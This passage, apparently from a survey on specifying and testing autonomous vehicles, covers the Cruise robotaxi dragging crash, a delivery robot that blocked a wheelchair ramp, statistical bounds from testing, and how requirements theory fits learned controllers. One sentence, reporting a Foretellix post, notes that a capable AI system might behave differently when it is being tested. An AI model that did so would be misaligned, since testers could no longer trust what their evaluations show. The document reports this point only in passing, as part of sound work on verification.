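Wan and colleagues also assume that only one component is at fault, because two independent faults in the same mile would be extremely rare. But faults are not always independent, since darkness can impair both detection and prediction. In their own motivating example, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The perception software kept changing its classification of her, each change erased the record of her movement, and the car then mispredicted her path.

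Sometimes engineers also need to know which part of a long requirement failed. *Search-based Trace Diagnostic for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Caldas, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that makes small changes to a violated requirement until the recorded run satisfies it. In one example, the tested car must open a side gap of more than 1 metre within a second when another car is close and its sideways position is between 0.5 and 3.5 metres. One run violated this requirement but satisfied it once the tool had reduced the 3.5 to about 2.8, so the failure occurred while the other car's sideways position was between about 2.8 and 3.5 metres. The tool's diagnoses agreed with experts' in 29 of 34 experiments. Caldas and colleagues stress that the altered requirements are meant to locate the failure, not to suggest what the requirement should be.

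### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Its operator was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the state regulator, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from these documents. Times are relative to the taxi's impact:

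| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | a human-driven Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | she lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | the taxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | the taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | the taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | it starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | it detects wheel slip and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | it comes to rest |

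R failed twice, and the two failures need separate verdicts because their causes differ.

Before the impact, the software predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked whether either would cross the taxi's path. Exponent found that it did not consider whether they might hit each other. In effect, the software assumed that other road users would not collide and throw somebody into the taxi's lane. Koopman notes that the prediction of the pedestrian's movement was machine-learned. That prediction was right at first, since she left the taxi's lane as expected, but the software did not account for what could happen to her next.

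Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have, and that the taxi might not have either, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Exponent calculated that a brake command up to 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it, and the Nissan had hit her two seconds before that, so a system that braked when it detected a pedestrian being hit in the next lane would have had time. Koopman argues that the taxi could have stopped in time even if it had not braked until the instant she landed in its lane.

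The dragging had a different cause. According to Exponent, the software wrongly concluded that the impact was on the taxi's side, which triggered a stop at the edge of the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The choice of stop appears to have been a written rule, since one type of collision triggered one named manoeuvre. Exponent's conclusions leave open whether the component that classified the collision was learned.

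Whether the taxi met S depends on how much of its software counts as the machine. If S covers only the rule for responding to a reported collision, the taxi met S, and D was false because the report and the map were wrong. If S covers all the software from the sensors onwards, the taxi violated S when it mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. Koopman reports that the investigators found no hardware or software failure, which fits the narrower reading of S.

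Correcting either the report or the map would probably have kept the taxi where it was. But neither correction would repair the argument that pulling over is safe, because a person can also end up under a car after a side impact. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software had not established that. Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for the state the taxi was trying to reach, does not guarantee minimal risk. The term means a stable stop, which is a proxy for safety that failed in this case.

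A better repair changes S so that it no longer depends on the car diagnosing the impact correctly. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes that the car wait for remote confirmation before it moves after a crash with a pedestrian. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it had moved off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. A waiting car can block an ambulance, and the car must still recognise that a pedestrian was involved, though that is easier than working out exactly where the pedestrian is.

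The dragging ended when the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others and stopped the car. This check did not depend on recognising a person. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

### Repairs that change only the documents

Someone can make a violation disappear without changing the car, either by narrowing the ODD or by weakening R. If the car hits pedestrians on wet roads, declaring wet roads outside the ODD makes those collisions spurious. The car that brakes from 20 metres on the wet road hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h, so it would pass if R forbade only collisions above 30 km/h.

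Narrowing the ODD repairs the fault only if something keeps the car inside it. The car has to detect a wet road, refuse to set off on one, and find a safe place to stop if rain begins during a trip. Each of these is a new requirement with its own assumptions, and the Cruise accident shows that pulling over can itself be dangerous.

REAL permits changes to requirements and to the ODD, and the experiment's fifth repair made the limits on visibility explicit. A limit on fog may be reasonable, but a similar limit on size, such as a guarantee to brake only for pedestrians who appear large enough in the image, would stop counting the collisions with children as violations without preventing any of them. Bennaceur and colleagues leave such decisions to stakeholders, none of whom took part in their evaluation.

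Weakening R is sometimes right, because no car can avoid every collision that other drivers cause. Van Lamsweerde and Letier require engineers who weaken a goal to also weaken every goal that depends on it. If "the car stops for pedestrians" becomes "the car stops for pedestrians on dry roads", then "pedestrians can cross safely" has to become "pedestrians can cross safely on dry roads". The people responsible for the crossing can then see that the goal no longer covers wet roads, and may reject the change.

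It may also be possible to give up the lower goal and still meet the higher one. In one example, a mine can take in too much water for the flow to be limited, but an alarm that gets the miners out in time still ensures that nobody drowns.

Automatic methods can repair a specification without weakening it. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which rewrites a logical task specification when training fails to reach a chosen success rate. The specification divides the task into legs, each going from one region to another while avoiding unsafe states. In one example, a robot has to pass through a middle region that contains a trap it can't escape. AutoSpec examines the failed attempts and redefines the region to exclude the trap. It can also enlarge the set of states to avoid, add a waypoint or offer another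 route. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one.

This guarantee covers only the original formula, which may omit something the designers wanted. If the formula never mentioned pedestrians, the refined version may still allow the robot to hit them. One of the procedures also shrinks the region where a leg begins by removing points from which the robot failed. This is sound in the middle of a task, because the previous leg must then end in the smaller region. Doing the same at the start of the whole task would amount to narrowing the ODD. The framework rules this out by requiring the first region to match the robot's possible starting states.

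When people make the repairs, they can save every failed run with the original requirements (R) and rerun them all after each repair. If a run's verdict changes from fail to pass but the car moves exactly as it did before, the repair changed only the documents.

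## How much do tested requirements say about untested ones?

Saved runs show engineers how a repaired car behaves in those runs, but not how it behaves in untested situations or whether it meets unwritten requirements. Statistics can be used to address untested situations if testers choose their runs in the right way. Unwritten requirements are much harder, and a theory published in October 2026 is an attempt to address them by treating requirements as something testers can also sample.

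### What failure-free runs show

Suppose a car violates its requirement in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If all n runs pass, testers can state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. To show at the same confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 4,740 runs in total.

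As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is not the probability that the car is safe enough. To get that, testers need a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for those effects. In testing, the equivalent question is how reliably the oracle detects failures. If it misses half of all collisions, 3,000 passes only put the collision rate below 2 in 1,000.

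The rule also requires independent runs with a constant probability of failure (O'Reilly, *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook). Driving tests often don't meet this requirement. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios in which only 4 were distinct and the other 48 differed only in objects irrelevant to the car's driving. If all 52 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% when they count as 52 independent runs, but 53% when they count as only 4.

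The bound applies only to the mix of situations the testers drew from. If one real trip in ten is wet and the simulator has no rain, a car that fails on every wet road can pass 3,000 simulated runs and fail on 10% of real trips. If the 2,000 gearbox runs were independent, they put the failure rate per run below 0.15%. But those runs included at most six shifts into first gear, so the failure rate per shift into first could be as high as 39%.

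A low failure rate also doesn't rule out a serious fault. A tester who ran 3,000 random encounters from Sheikhi and Bak's hardest benchmark, with the intruder flying straight, would have had a 98% chance of seeing no collision. The tester would then have correctly concluded that the collision rate was below 1 in 1,000.

### Why a search gives no failure rate

Falsification finds such faults by choosing runs that are likely to fail, but this makes the 3/n bound unusable, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones and the search samples situations out of proportion to how often they occur.

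The effect is easy to see in tests of a commercial driving system for trucks, which Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, report. The system's planner follows ranked rules and then optimises its path, so it is not a learned controller. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The team chose the errors in three ways:

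| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion model trained on the least safe runs | 300 | 3.1% |
| Reinforcement learning rewarded for likely collisions | 300 | 94.6% |

Only the top row supports a failure rate, which is below about 0.15% for this scenario and error model. The 94.6% measures how well the search learned to cause collisions. Its errors were far less probable under the error model than those the diffusion model found. The searches were still useful because they found collisions that 2,000 random runs had missed. The team counted five of the diffusion model's nine collisions as planner failures and the other four as unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough.

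The model of the errors is a domain assumption. Warner and colleagues treated it as an upper limit that a sensor must stay within, and did not measure a real sensor. The model scores the error at each moment separately, but a real detector that misplaces a vehicle may do so for many frames in a row. A sequence of errors that is almost impossible under the model might therefore be fairly common on the road.

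A search that finds no faults gives some reassurance, but nobody can quantify it without knowing how well the search finds faults. Testers can get a rough idea by running it on versions of the controller with known faults. If it misses those, finding nothing in the current version is little evidence that the version has no faults. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that neither stress testing nor estimates of failure probability produce guarantees, because they may not cover every scenario.

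### Estimating rare failures

Importance sampling finds failures efficiently, as a search does, but also gives a valid estimate of the failure rate. Testers sample dangerous situations more often than they normally occur, then give each run a weight equal to its normal probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose 1% of trips are on wet roads and testers make half their runs wet. Each wet run then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, all of them wet, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary random runs would produce only one failure on average, and more than a third of the time they would produce none.

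Such an estimate can be badly wrong if failures also occur where the testers hardly looked. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, therefore keep a share of ordinary runs in the mixture, which limits how large any weight can be. They prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

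where Z is the weighted failure rate in N runs, V is the variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. If half the runs are ordinary, W is 2.

One test used a simulated car that must brake to avoid the car ahead. The set of supposedly safe starting positions and speeds was calculated for a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the simulated car could manage only 3 m/s². Increasing the number of runs tenfold shrank the gap between the bound on the failure probability and its true value about tenfold, compared with only about threefold for ordinary sampling.

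The method has this advantage only if some runs fail. If none fail, Z and V are zero, and with half the runs ordinary, bringing the bound below 1 in 1,000 takes about 17,200 runs, compared with 3,000 for ordinary sampling. Testers must also know how probable each situation is. Dietrich and colleagues made all starting states in the set equally likely, which is convenient for a benchmark but unlikely to match real traffic.

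Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If the car comes within 5 metres of a pedestrian in a tenth of runs, within 1 metre in a tenth of those, and hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those, the collision rate is 1 in 1,000. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that engineers in industry already use similar techniques but still consider scenarios with many variables a serious obstacle.

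Failure-free runs also count for less when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much winter driving supports a claim about summer. In their example, the assessor starts 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. They calculate the lowest confidence in a summer rate below 1 in 1,000 that is compatible with these beliefs. After 200 failure-free summer runs, it is 84.4%. Another 1,000 failure-free runs in winter raise it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more in summer would.

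Most of that confidence came from the assessor's initial 80%, before any testing. The calculation also requires a reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse, which is missing when a car moves from dry roads to wet ones. It also assumes the car itself stays the same. The team leaves software changes to future work, so the method does not yet cover a retrained network.

### A robot that did nothing

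All of these methods take the requirement as given. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street in Pittsburgh when she found a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp ahead of her. She wrote in CityLab (2019) that it stayed there as the walk signal ended, and that she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. She got out of the road by forcing her wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp. The robot had not touched anyone, so a test oracle based only on collisions would have passed it.

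Yoav Hollander is the founder and chief technology officer of Foretellix, which makes tools for testing autonomous vehicles. His slides *Spec bugs* (2025) use the robot as an example of what he calls a spec bug, "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In an earlier Foretellix post, *It's the spec bugs that kill you* (2015), he uses the term broadly, to cover both a missing top-level requirement (a gap in R) and a failure to notice what a requirement implies for a lower-level specification (a wrongly derived S). He argues that such bugs kill more people than implementation faults do, but he bases this on experience and examples, not on a count.

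Hollander thinks that probably nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. But a spokesman for the robot's maker, Starship Technologies, told The Pitt News that the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and that the map of that intersection was wrong (*Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). If so, somebody had thought about where the robot should wait, and the fault was a false domain assumption. However, TribLive quotes another wheelchair user who got stuck behind a robot idling on a ramp for three cycles of the lights, which makes a single mapping error a less convincing explanation. The university resumed its tests after Starship changed the software, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. The incident is clear evidence that stillness can be dangerous, but only weak evidence that no one at the company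 had foreseen it.

### Drawing requirements at random

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet others. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of when a model fitted to a sample of examples will do well on new ones. They apply the same idea to a sample of requirements.

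A requirement t in their framework has three parts: a loss, which measures how badly a policy h does in a situation; a distribution of situations; and a threshold τₜ. The policy meets the requirement if its average loss over that distribution, rₜ(h), is at most τₜ. For a car, one requirement might limit how far its driving departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit the share of hazardous situations in which it collides.

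Because each requirement has its own threshold, good results on one cannot make up for bad results on another. Under a single average, a car could improve its score by imitating human lane-keeping more closely while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. With separate thresholds, closer imitation does not improve the result once the car meets the imitation requirement.

The theory then assumes a population T of requirements that together represent what people want. The aim is to find a policy with a low probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from it:

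Pr(rₜ(h) > τₜ), with t drawn from T.

If the population contained 20 equally likely requirements and the car violated one of them, this probability would be 5%.

To compare training with the wider population, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a smoother measure. The risk R(h; T) is the average over requirements of the squared amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold, counting zero where it does not. The misalignment gap is

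G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; training requirements).

A large gap means that success in training overstates how well the policy meets the other requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is small, because a policy that fails everywhere also has a small gap.

### What validation costs

Engineers can estimate the gap by testing a finished policy on requirements they kept out of training. In the simplest procedure, they draw N fresh requirements from the population and test the policy on k fresh examples of each. They do the same for N random picks from the training requirements, with repeats allowed, and subtract the two risks. If all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ when

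N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the engineers need 3,506 fresh requirements (N) and 10 examples of each (k), or 35,060 examples. The comparison with training requires another 35,060, for a total of 70,120.

An error of 0.1 also allows large violations, because the measure squares each one. A policy that exceeds every threshold in the population by 0.3 has a risk of only 0.09. Suppose each threshold allows collisions in 1% of hazardous situations. Even if the car had no violations in training and the estimated gap was zero, the theorem alone would not rule out collisions in 31% of those situations. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 requirements and 70 million examples.

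The paper also presents an estimator that tests most requirements on one or two examples and only a few thoroughly. The number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that rate in general. At practical accuracies, however, the simple procedure needs less data. With the sample sizes used in their proof, the new estimator would need about a million fresh requirements and four million examples for an error of 0.1. It needs fewer examples than the simple procedure only at errors below about 0.0015, and it always needs more requirements. A tighter proof might reduce these sample sizes.

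The pass-or-fail certificate needs far fewer examples. Engineers draw requirements, test each on a fixed number of examples, and accept the policy only if it passes every one. With 60 fresh requirements and 35 examples of each (2,100 in total), a policy that violates more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. This is close to the 3/n rule, with n counting requirements instead of runs. The bound is 6/n because the 35 examples might reveal a violation only half the time.

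With a margin of 0.1, the car with a 1% threshold could collide in 11% of hazardous situations. A margin of 0.001 would be more suitable, but it takes about 350,000 examples of each requirement.

All these results assume that engineers stop changing the policy before they draw the requirements for validation. If they use the failures to retrain it, they need to draw a new set of requirements.

### Training on many requirements

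Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method, proxy-boosting, which repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to minimise a weighted average of the losses for all training requirements, with equal weights at first.
2. Test it on fresh examples of each requirement.
3. Raise the weights of the requirements it meets poorly, lower the others, and train again.

The final controller picks one of the resulting policies at random for each drive. The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the controller's average loss is below the threshold for every training requirement. It does not guarantee this for each policy, so a passenger may get one that violates a requirement the policies meet on average.

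The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. There must be a single policy that meets every requirement by a margin, and the training in step 1 must come close to the best possible result every time. If the margin left after training errors is 0.1, then for 100 requirements and 95% confidence the theorem calls for about 24,000 rounds, each producing a trained policy. Even then, the guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. The paper leaves open how many of those a learner needs before it will meet unseen ones.

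### Requirements of a new kind

The main difficulty is defining the population of requirements from which the tested ones are drawn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that every guarantee is relative to this population, and that how to construct one that represents people's intentions is an open problem. Engineers can draw only from requirements that some person or program can produce, not from everything people want.

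Suppose a team had written thousands of requirements for the delivery robot, covering collisions, speed, crossing on red and staying on the pavement, and all of them concerned what the robot does while moving. The team trains on a random half and finds that the robot meets every requirement in the other half, so the estimated gap is zero. But no number of random draws from this set would produce a requirement not to block a ramp while standing still, and the robot still strands Ackerman in the road.

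Including the requirement is not enough if it has little weight. If its weight is 1 in 1,000, a certificate based on 60 draws will leave it out 94% of the time. The larger procedure, with 3,506 draws, would probably include it, but even a total violation adds at most 0.001 to a risk that the engineers measure to within 0.1. Somebody has to think of the requirement and decide in advance to give it more weight.

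Requirements drawn from a list are also less independent than they seem. A team that thinks of pedestrians will usually think of cyclists too, so a car trained to avoid pedestrians and tested on cyclists is being tested on something close to its training. The paper warns that a large collection of near-duplicates may leave important aspects of a task unspecified. A harder test would hold out a whole kind of requirement, such as everything about obstructing people, and train on the rest. But even if the team could draw kinds at random, success on ten out of ten would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate for new kinds is below 26%.

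The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian is another example. A list of requirements about avoiding collisions, however long, gives little guidance on what a car should do when a person is underneath it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the requirements and examine failures to find missing ones. This would make it practical to write thousands of requirements, whereas Berducci and colleagues wrote seven by hand for their race cars. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that the system that writes the requirements and the one that learns from them may share blind spots. If neither system recognizes that a parked robot can be dangerous, testing against the held-out requirements will not reveal that danger.

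The theory is still useful within a population people have good reason to trust, because it shows that a million more runs under the same ten requirements do not increase the number of requirements tested.

### Coverage-driven verification

Hollander's alternative does not depend on a population. Coverage-driven verification, which he helped to originate for checking computer chips, is a systematic way to generate varied tests and keep track of what they have covered. For a car, it works roughly like this:

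1. Engineers list the dimensions along which situations vary, such as weather, road layout, the behaviour of other drivers, and faults in the car.
2. They divide each dimension into values and choose which combinations to track. Each tracked combination is a "bucket".
3. A program generates simulated runs for the buckets and randomises everything else.
4. Automatic checks look for violations, and the results go back to the buckets.
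5. Engineers look at where coverage is thin or failures are common, then add dimensions, checks and runs.

Six dimensions of five values each give 15,625 full combinations but only 375 buckets that combine two values. Each run falls into 15 buckets, one for every pair of dimensions, so about 75,000 runs, spread evenly, would put 3,000 in every bucket. If none of them fails, that is enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each bucket. Engineers still have to weight the results by how often each bucket occurs in real driving to get an overall failure rate.

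After a failure, engineers vary the run slightly to see how large the failing region is. A Foretellix post that applies the method to AI alignment attributes the failure to too little training in that region if the map already had a bucket for it. If the map contained nothing about the region, the post calls the failure a spec bug, and the engineers add the missing dimension and write the missing requirement.

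Hollander recommends looking for spec bugs by combining many kinds of risk lightly instead of exploring one in depth. He also advises working outwards from each bug to similar ones, and testing just outside the operational design domain, for instance in snow if the car isn't meant to drive in it. The post on alignment suggests reading accident reports for ideas, but says that success takes talent and luck.

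Whether this would have caught the motionless robot depends on what the engineers had put in the simulator. If it contained wheelchair users, kerb ramps and traffic lights, random combinations would eventually have put a robot on a ramp in front of somebody crossing. But that run would still have passed a check for collisions. The engineers would also have needed a check on the people, for example that nobody is still in the road when the lights change. They could write such a check without foreseeing a robot that does nothing, and it would also catch a robot that drops its cargo on the ramp.

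Coverage-driven verification doesn't give a probability that a system will meet a requirement nobody wrote down. Testers track how often they find new bugs, but Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* points out that when discoveries level off despite continued effort, either the remaining risk is low or the tests are failing to find the remaining bugs. It adds that a capable AI system might be behaving differently under test, which the next section discusses. Foretellix makes its money from this kind of testing, and the paper gives examples in its favour but doesn't compare how many spec bugs teams find with and without it.

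One piece of his advice conflicts with the theory of held-out requirements. In the post on alignment, he recommends using the same map for training and testing so that the two stay consistent. This is an efficient way to repair known weaknesses, and random generation still produces new runs. But if the map has no wheelchair users, the controller will be neither trained nor tested on them.

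## Where do these concepts strain when behaviour is learned?

In Jackson's scheme, people who understand the world write a specification S, and programmers can then build a machine that meets S without understanding the world themselves. Training removes this handover, because engineers supply data or rewards and a search procedure produces the machine. The concepts that depend on the handover, especially S itself, are the hardest to apply to a learned controller.

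### When nobody has written S

Aircraft manufacturers refine the requirements for a whole system until each item in it, including each piece of software, has a complete specification. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, argue that engineers usually cannot do this for a neural network, because the only statement of what the network should do is a set of examples, which they call a "pointwise, non-comprehensive" specification. Recordings of human drivers, for instance, might show braking at 20 metres on one street and at 23 on another, which leaves open what a car should do at 21 metres on a third. They add that even a complete specification would not be enough, because training does not guarantee that the network will meet it.

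Clavière and colleagues therefore skip S and check the requirement R directly. In effect, they replace D, S ⊢ R with D, N ⊢ R, where N is the network itself. Their software combines a model of the physical system with the trained networks, calculates a set containing every state the combined system can reach, and checks that set for collisions. They applied it to the ACAS Xu networks, in encounters where the intruder first appears 8,000 feet away and then flies straight.

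This gives up the division of labour that Jackson values S for. If the sensors turned out to detect intruders only at 6,000 feet, the team would have to analyse the networks again, even though they had not changed. It would also have to repeat the analysis after every retraining.

Berry would keep the specification, S, but widen it to include training data, performance measures and thresholds. Bennaceur and colleagues also include the model's configuration and the control logic around it. Whether an implementer can still build to such an S depends on its wording. Jackson requires that a programmer be able to show that a program meets S without appealing to facts about the environment. "Detect at least 99% of the pedestrians on public roads" fails this test, because showing that a program meets it requires facts about the pedestrians on those roads.

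"Report a pedestrian in at least 9,900 of the 10,000 images in this file" qualifies as a specification, since a computer can check it without anyone looking at a street. But a program that memorised those images and never reported a pedestrian in any other would also meet it. To infer how a network will perform on the road, engineers also need the premise that a network that does well on the file will do about as well on the road. This premise can't be one of the domain assumptions, D, because Jackson defines those as true whatever the machine does, and the premise is false for the program that memorised the images.

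Engineers can repair this by drawing the file at random from road images and hiding it from the developers, although the developers must then meet a specification they are not allowed to read. Success on the file is then statistical evidence of how the program will perform on the road, regardless of how it works inside. The only assumption required in D is that the sample represents the roads where people will drive the car.

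Bennaceur and colleagues use S to describe the system as built. This also avoids the difficulty, because there is no separate implementer to satisfy. But "D and S entail R" then means only that the finished system meets its requirements, which is close to what Clavière's group tries to prove.

The committee drafting the aviation standard ED-324 is attempting a compromise. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft treats the learned models and the processing of their inputs and outputs as a "machine learning constituent" with its own functional requirements. Engineers check that these requirements are correct and complete, then train the model. They still hand their work to programmers who follow the existing software standards, but they hand over the trained model instead of a written specification. The first version will cover only the lower criticality levels, C and D, because the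 committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the model that flies. It wants applicants to write requirements about the model's measurable properties, such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in input and how much of the input range the data cover. One of its definitions shows how easily the specification, S, can end up ruling nothing out. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it defines "intended behavior" as the model's output for inputs inside its operational design domain. Taken literally, this definition means that a detector is behaving as intended even when it misses a child in daylight on an ordinary street.

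### Data that both describe and instruct

A sentence in a traditional requirements document expresses either a fact or a wish, whereas a training example serves as both. The label "pedestrian" on an image records what the image shows and is also the output the machine should produce for similar images. A recording of human driving likewise shows both what drivers did and what the machine should do.

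A recording of human driving can be accurate and still be a bad thing to imitate, for example if the drivers in it pass cyclists at half a metre. Berry accepts what people do in practice as correct, while trying to avoid bias, because no better specification of the task exists. Kang and Shaw warn that a system that faithfully reproduces biased human decisions might arguably be correct and still be unacceptable.

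Training data that instruct a detector well can also describe the world poorly. Suppose 5% of the pedestrians in a city are children, and a detector keeps missing them. The engineers might raise the share of children among the pedestrians in the training images to 30%. This should help the detector, but it would deliberately violate Berry's condition that the data represent the real world.

Jackson's distinction still applies here because it is between statements, and two statements can be about the same thing. He notes that a person or a device may have given properties and also be subject to demands, and that engineers should keep the two apart. For a data set, they could record how the images were collected ("on dry roads, in daylight, in one city") and, separately, what the network should learn from them. They could require a representative sample for testing and allow a deliberately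 unbalanced one for training.

The training procedure receives only the examples. A note that drivers in some recordings pass too close to cyclists has no effect on the network unless somebody also removes those recordings, corrects them or gives them less weight.

### From entailment to probability

Jackson's satisfaction argument is a deduction, so the requirement R either follows or doesn't. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians violates the specification "report every pedestrian" several times a day on a busy street. Because the argument takes that specification as a premise, it doesn't establish R on the occasions when the detector misses someone.

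Deduction still helps, because if the argument from D and S to R is valid, R can fail only when D or S fails. Therefore

P(R fails) ≤ P(D fails) + P(S fails).

If the road is too slippery in 1% of approaches to a pedestrian and the controller brakes too late in 0.2%, the car hits somebody in at most 1.2% of approaches, even if the two failures are not independent. This bound requires a valid argument that the car hits nobody when neither failure occurs, so engineers still have to do Jackson's deduction first. The bound also grows with the number of assumptions. Fifty assumptions that each fail in 0.1% of approaches allow a failure rate of up to 5%.

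Safety engineers used probabilities long before neural networks. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aviation requirement that a catastrophic failure should have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours (more than 340,000 years) without a failure. Engineers instead reach such figures by combining the failure rates of separate parts, for example by arguing that two independent sensors will almost never fail together. Independence is harder to argue for two networks trained on the same images, because both may make the same mistake, such as failing to detect a child.

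Requirements engineers were slow to supply methods for this. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013) wrote in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* that existing techniques gave little support for judging how likely obstacles are and how much they matter. They proposed attaching probabilities to goals and obstacles. Engineers estimate how often each basic obstacle occurs, calculate from this how often the high-level goal will hold, and compare the result with the required rate. They can then focus on the obstacles that most reduce how often the goal holds.

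The calculation covers only the obstacles on the list. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering* also treats the adequacy and completeness of the requirements and assumptions as uncertain. For example, engineers who forgot about people falling into the lane would not discover the omission by making an estimate for wet roads.

*Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) describes another proposal, by Jureta and colleagues, to replace entailment with a "defeasible" relation, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If D states that full braking always slows the car at 7 m/s², then R, that the car will stop in time, still follows after we add that the road is wet. Under a defeasible relation, D can state that full braking *normally* slows the car at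 7 m/s², and R no longer follows once we add the wet road.

Requiring only that the entailment normally holds is closer to how engineers reason, and Kaindl and Ferdigg think the stricter version was never realistic. But "normally" doesn't specify how often exceptions occur. It also makes a single failed run weaker evidence, because a failure that would refute an entailment may count only as an exception to a rule that normally holds. For safety-critical systems the probabilistic version seems more useful, because its probabilities can be checked against how the system performs on the road.

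### Terms that nobody can turn into a rule

Words such as "pedestrian" cause less trouble in R than in S. Jackson thought every rule for recognising things in the world would be imperfect and need only be good enough for the system's purpose and lifetime. He writes that "It is a bird" would do for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution. People who investigate a crash can nearly always agree on whether the victim was a pedestrian, so R can use the word.

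Jackson could demand more precision of the specification S because, as he puts it, we may be unsure whether one car hit another, but a computer always registers which key somebody pressed. A camera image is also a signal at the interface, and each pixel has an exact value, but nobody can write a condition on those values that holds for pedestrians and nothing else.

Berry discusses a benchmark for "pedestrian" by Rahimi and colleagues, who offer the specification that a detector shall be able to detect pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and on a wheelchair. Berry doubts that this is easier to act on than the kind of statement it was meant to improve, such as that the pedestrian's position should be accurate to within half a metre. Testers can use the list to decide which images to collect, but implementers can't learn from it what a person on a scooter looks like in pixels.

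Jackson's solution is to avoid unreliable terms where possible. To describe an airline, he starts from take-offs and landings, which are easy to recognise, and defines a "trip" in terms of them. He avoids the word "flight" because people disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether one flight can use two aircraft. Similarly, a car's designers could replace "pedestrian" with "anything in the lane that the laser scanner measures as more than 30 centimetres high". A car that brakes for such objects doesn't need to classify a person pushing a bicycle.

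This makes S implementable, but it also makes the car brake for empty cardboard boxes. It still fails for people who are not yet in the lane. To slow down for someone about to step off the kerb, the car has to distinguish that person from a lamp post.

Where the word is unavoidable, the instructions given to image labellers serve as its recognition rule, specifying whether a reflection in a shop window or a child in a pram counts. Requirements engineers have begun to treat these instructions as part of their subject, for example in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025).

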